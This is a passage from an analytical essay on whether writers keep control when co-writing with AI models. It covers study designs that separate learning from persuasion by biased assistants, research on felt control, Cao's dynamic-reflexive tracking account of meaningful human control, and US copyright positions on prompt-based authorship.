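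The group that receives drafts made for someone else can't control them. If its members also report that the drafts are getting closer to what they want, then the same amount of apparent progress among people who do give feedback doesn't come from steering. This comparison accounts for changing aims, as blind rewriting accounted for luck in the picture-copying study.

| Explanation | Ranking after the session | After seeing the other drafts | Choice weeks later |
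|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | changes | mostly stays changed | the final story |
| Persuasion | moves toward the drafts received | moves back, at least partly | less predictable |
| Settling | stays the same, but a worse passage is now acceptable | stays the same | the version written to the original aim |

The patterns would be evidence but not proof, because persuasion can last and would then look like learning. People can also learn different things from cosy drafts and dark ones, so a difference between the groups doesn't show that anyone was misled. Writing down an aim may make people reluctant to change it, so another group should skip the first step.

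Existing studies have used parts of this design. Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded opinions weeks in advance, and *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* recorded each judgement just before the AI could affect it. Its participants decided whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.72% of cases when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. These changes show that the AI influenced people, but not whether they had looked again at the faces, trusted the AI or merely given in.

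### Feeling in control

In *Beyond chat*, Ocampo, Bown and Grace (2025) tested whether people feel more involved when they can edit the text alongside the model. They had 23 visitors to a Sydney museum write short science-fiction stories in 2023. Twelve used only a chat window, and 11 also had a shared editor. Those with the editor were more likely to say that the story contained their own words and less likely to say that the AI did most of the work, but the differences between the groups' ratings weren't statistically significant.

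A second study in 2024 gave 25 people an improved editor, and 20 of them described the experience as highly enjoyable. Some said it gave them more agency than ChatGPT, but they were comparing from memory because the study had no second group. Neither study recorded what people wanted to write or measured how close they came. Several participants also couldn't tell which parts the AI had changed, which made it hard for them to object to those changes.

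People can feel in control even when a model strongly influences them. One of Bhat and colleagues' interviewees denied being influenced because they had rejected some suggestions. But being able to reject suggestions doesn't give a writer control over which ideas come up. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (2025) defines full control as being able to remove or alter what the AI contributes, and by that definition all of these writers had full control.

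*MOSAAIC* (Issak, Rezwana and Harteveld, 2025) draws on 172 papers to give a more useful description of control, dividing it into autonomy (choosing one's own creative actions), initiative (contributing without being asked) and authority (making the decisions). The writers in the autocomplete experiments kept authority, while the assistant took much of the initiative. The framework doesn't include a way to measure initiative or authority.

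People can also feel they had less control than they did. One museum visitor who used only the chat said the story "does not feel like my work, even though I gave all the ideas". Felt control is worth measuring because it affects whether people enjoy the work and regard it as theirs, but measuring it can't replace comparing what they wanted with what they got.

### Meaningful human control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a stricter notion in 2018, under which people have meaningful control over an automated system if it meets two conditions. *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. *Tracing* requires that its behaviour lead back to at least one identifiable person who understands what the system can do and their own role in using it.

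*What Makes Creation Human?* (Cao, 2026) applies this idea to authorship. If someone asks for a cat in boots and gets one, the system has followed the request, but the person's reasons may have shaped very little of the picture. The number of prompts doesn't show how much the person shaped the work, because a person can write hundreds while only reacting to what the system offers. A person can also leave all the drawing to the model and still decide the theme, the structure and what counts as good.

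The usual tracking condition seems to assume that the reasons exist before the work starts. Cao replaces it with dynamic-reflexive tracking, which has four conditions:

- The person's reasons can form and change during the work.
- The person evaluates these changes and accepts, rejects or revises them, though not necessarily in words.
- The changed reasons affect how the work develops.
- The person can reject the system's default direction and start one that it didn't offer.

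Suppose the writer sees the ending in which the keeper returns the letter to the wall, and realises that her story is about leaving things alone. She then cuts a scene in which the keeper questions the villagers. She didn't have this reason when she began, but it meets all four conditions, so the story's new direction is hers. Judging only by her first prompt would give the wrong answer.

### A developed reason or an induced one

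The harder case is a writer whose reason for changing their aim came from a biased assistant. Someone in the autocomplete experiments may have formed a new opinion while writing, checked each suggestion against what they believed, and let the new opinion shape the rest of the essay. They could have rejected every suggestion and argued the opposite. On a lenient reading, they also meet all four conditions, although with an assistant biased the other way they might have reached the opposite view by the same steps.

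Cao replies to two related objections. One is that people may invent reasons afterwards to justify a result they happened to like. The third condition rules out invented reasons, since they made no difference to the work, but it doesn't rule out induced reasons, which do make a difference. The other objection is that no artist's reasons are free of outside influence. Cao agrees, but holds that influence becomes a problem when the person can no longer easily identify, contest or redirect it. Fourati and colleagues distinguish influence from manipulation in much the same way.

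The condition then depends on what counts as identifying an influence. Knowing about the bias in general isn't enough, since participants whom the researchers had warned about it shifted as much as the others. But if a writer must know where each reason came from, the condition excludes too much. For example, a novelist who has forgotten which book she learned to distrust sentimentality from still has good reason to cut the keeper's tears.

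Dynamic-reflexive tracking can rule out a reason that played no part in the work, but it can't reliably distinguish a developed reason from an induced one. Cao presents it as a standard for judging control rather than a way to measure it, and suggests that researchers compare what creators say with their revision histories. A revision history would show that the writer's aim changed after the third draft, but not whether she would have kept the new aim after reading a good draft of the opposite kind.

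The writer can partly check for herself whether a change of aim is her own. The questions Cao proposes for creators include what the AI produced that changed their view, why it did so, and whether they can formulate a direction the system didn't offer. Before committing to the new aim, the writer could also ask the AI for the best version of the story she originally had in mind. If she still prefers the new aim, she has better reason to regard the change as her own.

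### Prompts and authorship in US copyright law

Cao's account isn't meant to answer the narrower question of whether a person who steers a model counts as an author under copyright law. In a report published in January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users of current, generally available systems enough control over the output to count as its authors. It reasoned that the same prompt can produce many different results, and that revising a prompt repeatedly doesn't change this. People can still claim copyright in their own material where it remains perceptible in the output, and in their creative arrangement or modification of what the model produced. The writer could have a claim to the sentences she wrote or rewrote, but not to a draft she obtained only by asking for it to be colder. The report guides the Office's decisions on registration but doesn't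 bind the courts. In March 2025 a federal appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author, but the applicant in that case had named a machine as the sole author, so the court didn't have to decide how much control a person can exercise through prompts.
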